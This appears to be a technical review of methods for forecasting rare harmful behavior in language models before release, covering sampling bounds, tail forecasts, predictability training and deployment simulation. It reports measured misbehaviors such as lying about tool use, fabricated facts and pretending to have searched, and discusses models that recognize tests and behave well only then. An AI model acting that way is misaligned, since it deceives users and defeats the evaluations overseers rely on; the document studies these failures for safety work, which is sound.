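If a test of $n$ samples finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the equivalent result that a behavior with a rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

With 10,000 clean responses, the bound is 30 per 100,000, about 27 times the true rate in the running example. Lowering the bound to 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 clean responses, and a model has to be much safer than that to pass reliably. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per 100,000 would produce 300,000 responses without a failure only 22% of the time.

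The bound also requires independent draws from real traffic. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in real traffic always elicits harm, and a developer samples 100 rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts. The test set has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, counting all 100,000 rollouts as independent would give a bound of 3 per 100,000, when the true rate is 100 per 100,000. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful responses, the bound also rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

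For a test that draws prompts from a different distribution $q$, the bound on the deployment rate is

$$H\le\max_x\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{3}{n}.$$

If half of the test prompts come from class B, the bound is about $6/n$. If 99% do, it is about $300/n$, and if the test leaves out class A, there is no bound.

Ruling out failures that nobody anticipated takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the $3/n$ figure.

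### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A pass-or-fail count ignores how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use that information to forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ deployment prompts from a much smaller number of test prompts, $m$:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
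3. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the $i$-th highest as one that a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts would exceed.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$, where $S$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$.
5. Set $S=1/n$ and solve for the forecast score, $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$, then convert it back to a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which predicts that the upper tails of many distributions are approximately straight on this scale. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the tenth worst has 0.001%, and those between them lie on the line. Then $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt falls by 40% with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, from 6.9 at 1,000 to 4.1 at 10,000 and 2.5 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to have an elicitation probability of about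 8%, although the highest in the test was 0.1%.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts for the worst prompt in a set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

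The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, though mostly at probabilities too small to matter. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

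The worst prompt's elicitation probability differs from the harm rate $H$. The forecast closest to $H$ is for aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$, which is about $nH$ when it is small. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That may be accurate enough to warn of a serious problem, but not to compare two training mixtures.

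Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any response containing a key ingredient or term, using 100 to 500 rollouts per prompt. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But that many rollouts can't measure probabilities much below 0.2%, so the test covers only fairly vulnerable prompts. Estimators for a single prompt, such as the one Angell and colleagues built from an unsafe copy of the model, could estimate smaller probabilities.

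All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

### Why the forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score into parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ is the noise from estimating each score's probability from its rank. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the true probability of a score that high varies between samples, and its logarithm is lower on average than the method assumes. A line fitted through ten points therefore tends to overestimate the risk. A different formula for the fractions in step 3 removes this bias but not the noise.

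$C$ comes from curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend. The remainder is small for some tail shapes and about as large as $T$ for others.

$G$ appears when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from class B. If it contains none, every measured probability is about one in a million, and so is the forecast. Yet 100,000 deployment prompts would include about 100 from class B, each with an elicitation probability of 1%.

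An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, emphasized that forecasts are typically too high, which is the safer direction. But Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts for each substance with one model following one instruction, so those prompts probably included fewer rare types of prompt than a collection from thousands of users.

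Making the test prompts more like real traffic doesn't fully solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still differ by any amount in worst-case risk if the deployment is large enough.

### Training the model to be predictable

If a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no method that sees only common prompts can forecast the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small part, which stands for the test, and a large part, which stands for deployment. They fit the line to the small part and minimize

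$$\mathcal L=\sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q(y_j)-Y^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where $Y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score in the large part, $y_j$ is its estimated rarity on a logarithmic scale, $\hat Q$ is the line's forecast at that rarity, and $w_j$ is a weight. The sum covers only scores rarer than anything in the small part.

A model could make its failures more predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore discards any part of the update that would raise a prompt's risk score. It also uses a KL penalty to limit changes to the model's other behavior.

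The main language-model test was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training directly to lower the risk scores cut it less than sixfold. Both approaches reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

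On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at both kinds of training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores depended on a single token. The training also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, including the rare kinds. A developer who already has those prompts could train on them directly, so the method is most useful for making repeated forecasts from small samples. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for harmful answers in general.

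### Whether training on the highest-scoring prompts breaks the forecast

A developer who measures elicitation probabilities will want to train on the highest-scoring prompts, which also determine the forecast line. Neither team tested how training on them affects later forecasts, so what follows is inference.

The developer needs a fresh sample of prompts for each forecast, because reusing the test set can make the forecast far too low. In the earlier example with 1,000 test prompts, suppose training removes the failures on the ten worst prompts and changes nothing else. The next ten then become the worst in the test set. A line fitted through them gives a forecast of about 0.02% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but the worst of 100,000 new prompts would still reach about 8%.

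Fresh prompts may not be enough. Training on the highest scorers fixes the kinds of failure common enough to appear in a sample. If rarer kinds remain, they make up a larger share of the remaining risk, and the next sample will probably miss them too. $G$ would then grow relative to the forecast even as the model became safer.

The closest experiments are somewhat encouraging. Direct risk training improved the forecasts in the password game and cut the squared error 15-fold in a simulated maze with rare traps. But in both experiments, the training data included the rare kind of case by design, and a developer selecting from a small sample would lack such cases.

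### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues sample prompts at random instead of choosing them. Their method, deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur in deployment. This is ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, with the previous model's traffic used in place of $d(x)$. After release, the researchers check the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations.

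The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models, with names and other identifying details removed. It excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and use through OpenAI's API. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results, although it updated the simulation after the model's release.

The simulation predicted large changes well. Among disallowed kinds of content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, on which they never produced a failure. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026)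 reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

Individual forecasts varied a great deal, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
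| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three.

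Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation did no better than assuming the rate hadn't changed. It was more accurate for 11 of them, but its average score on the planned statistical test was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, and in 3 of the 9 others. When the rate changes little, the simulation's own errors can be larger than the error from using the old rate. A developer doesn't know beforehand whether the rate will change a lot, but training that deliberately changes the prompt mixture is more likely than most to cause a large change.

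To find the source of the errors, the team also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The change in users' prompts between releases therefore added fairly little error, although a major new feature could change the prompts more.

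Agents with tools are harder to simulate, because a new model can't safely repeat real actions. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use. When a model was shown a real and a simulated conversation, it identified the real one only about half the time. In September 2026, OpenAI used the method on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor. Employees' tasks differ from customers', so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

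OpenAI estimates that these experiments can't measure harms rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At the running example's harm rate, 200,000 conversations would contain about two harmful responses.

### Whether models recognize the test

A model that behaves well only when it notices signs of a test, like the cue-dependent policies discussed earlier, will fail less often in testing than in deployment. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed awareness of testing in different settings. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any discussion of how someone might monitor or grade it.

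| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about monitoring or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

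The simulation was close to real use on all three measures. The classifier seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. The model classified almost every AIME problem as a test but seldom reasoned about grading while solving one.

The comparison did not include a standard set of harmful requests or jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how recognizable harmlessness tests are. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests use prompts from real traffic, which keeps them from being recognizable as tests. Those prompts could still be unrepresentative in other ways, as the hard prompts were.

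### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Volunteers had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to their publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat simulation was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models misbehaved less, compared with 50% for guessing.

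Sheahan and Carroll ran the test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviors most closely tied to tool use and long tasks than for the other behaviors. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages. A small developer without its own traffic could use WildChat to find the more common failures in chat, but it would need other prompts for agents.

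### Choosing the next round of training prompts

Simulation is the best way to learn which failures users encounter, and therefore which kinds of prompts deserve more weight, but it produces few training examples. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 responses, 200,000 conversations would yield about seven failures. A developer could seed a prompt generator with these, then use new conversations for the next estimate.

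A sample of deployment conversations could also reveal over-refusal, which Williams and colleagues did not track. Needless refusals are far more common than the harms in the running example. If a new mixture made the model refuse 1% of ordinary requests, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 refusals.

Selected prompts are far more efficient than ordinary traffic for comparing two mixtures on a known kind of harm. Suppose one mixture leaves class B's elicitation probability at 1% and another lowers it to 0.5%. About 4,700 rollouts on class B from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same test on ordinary traffic would take about 5.3 million rollouts from each model. The selected prompts must be new to both models, and the result applies only to class B.

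Tail forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for more prompts. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap prompt writer and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, aiming to find the single most dangerous prompt on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the writer that was more often best. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

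The $3/n$ bound helps the developer decide when to stop working on a class of prompts. If 10,000 new class B prompts produced no harmful responses, class B's elicitation probability would be below about 0.03%, and its contribution to the harm rate would be below about 0.03 per 100,000. Class A contributes 0.1 per 100,000, so further work on class B could remove less than a quarter of the remaining harm. The developer would do better to use the next rollouts on ordinary prompts.
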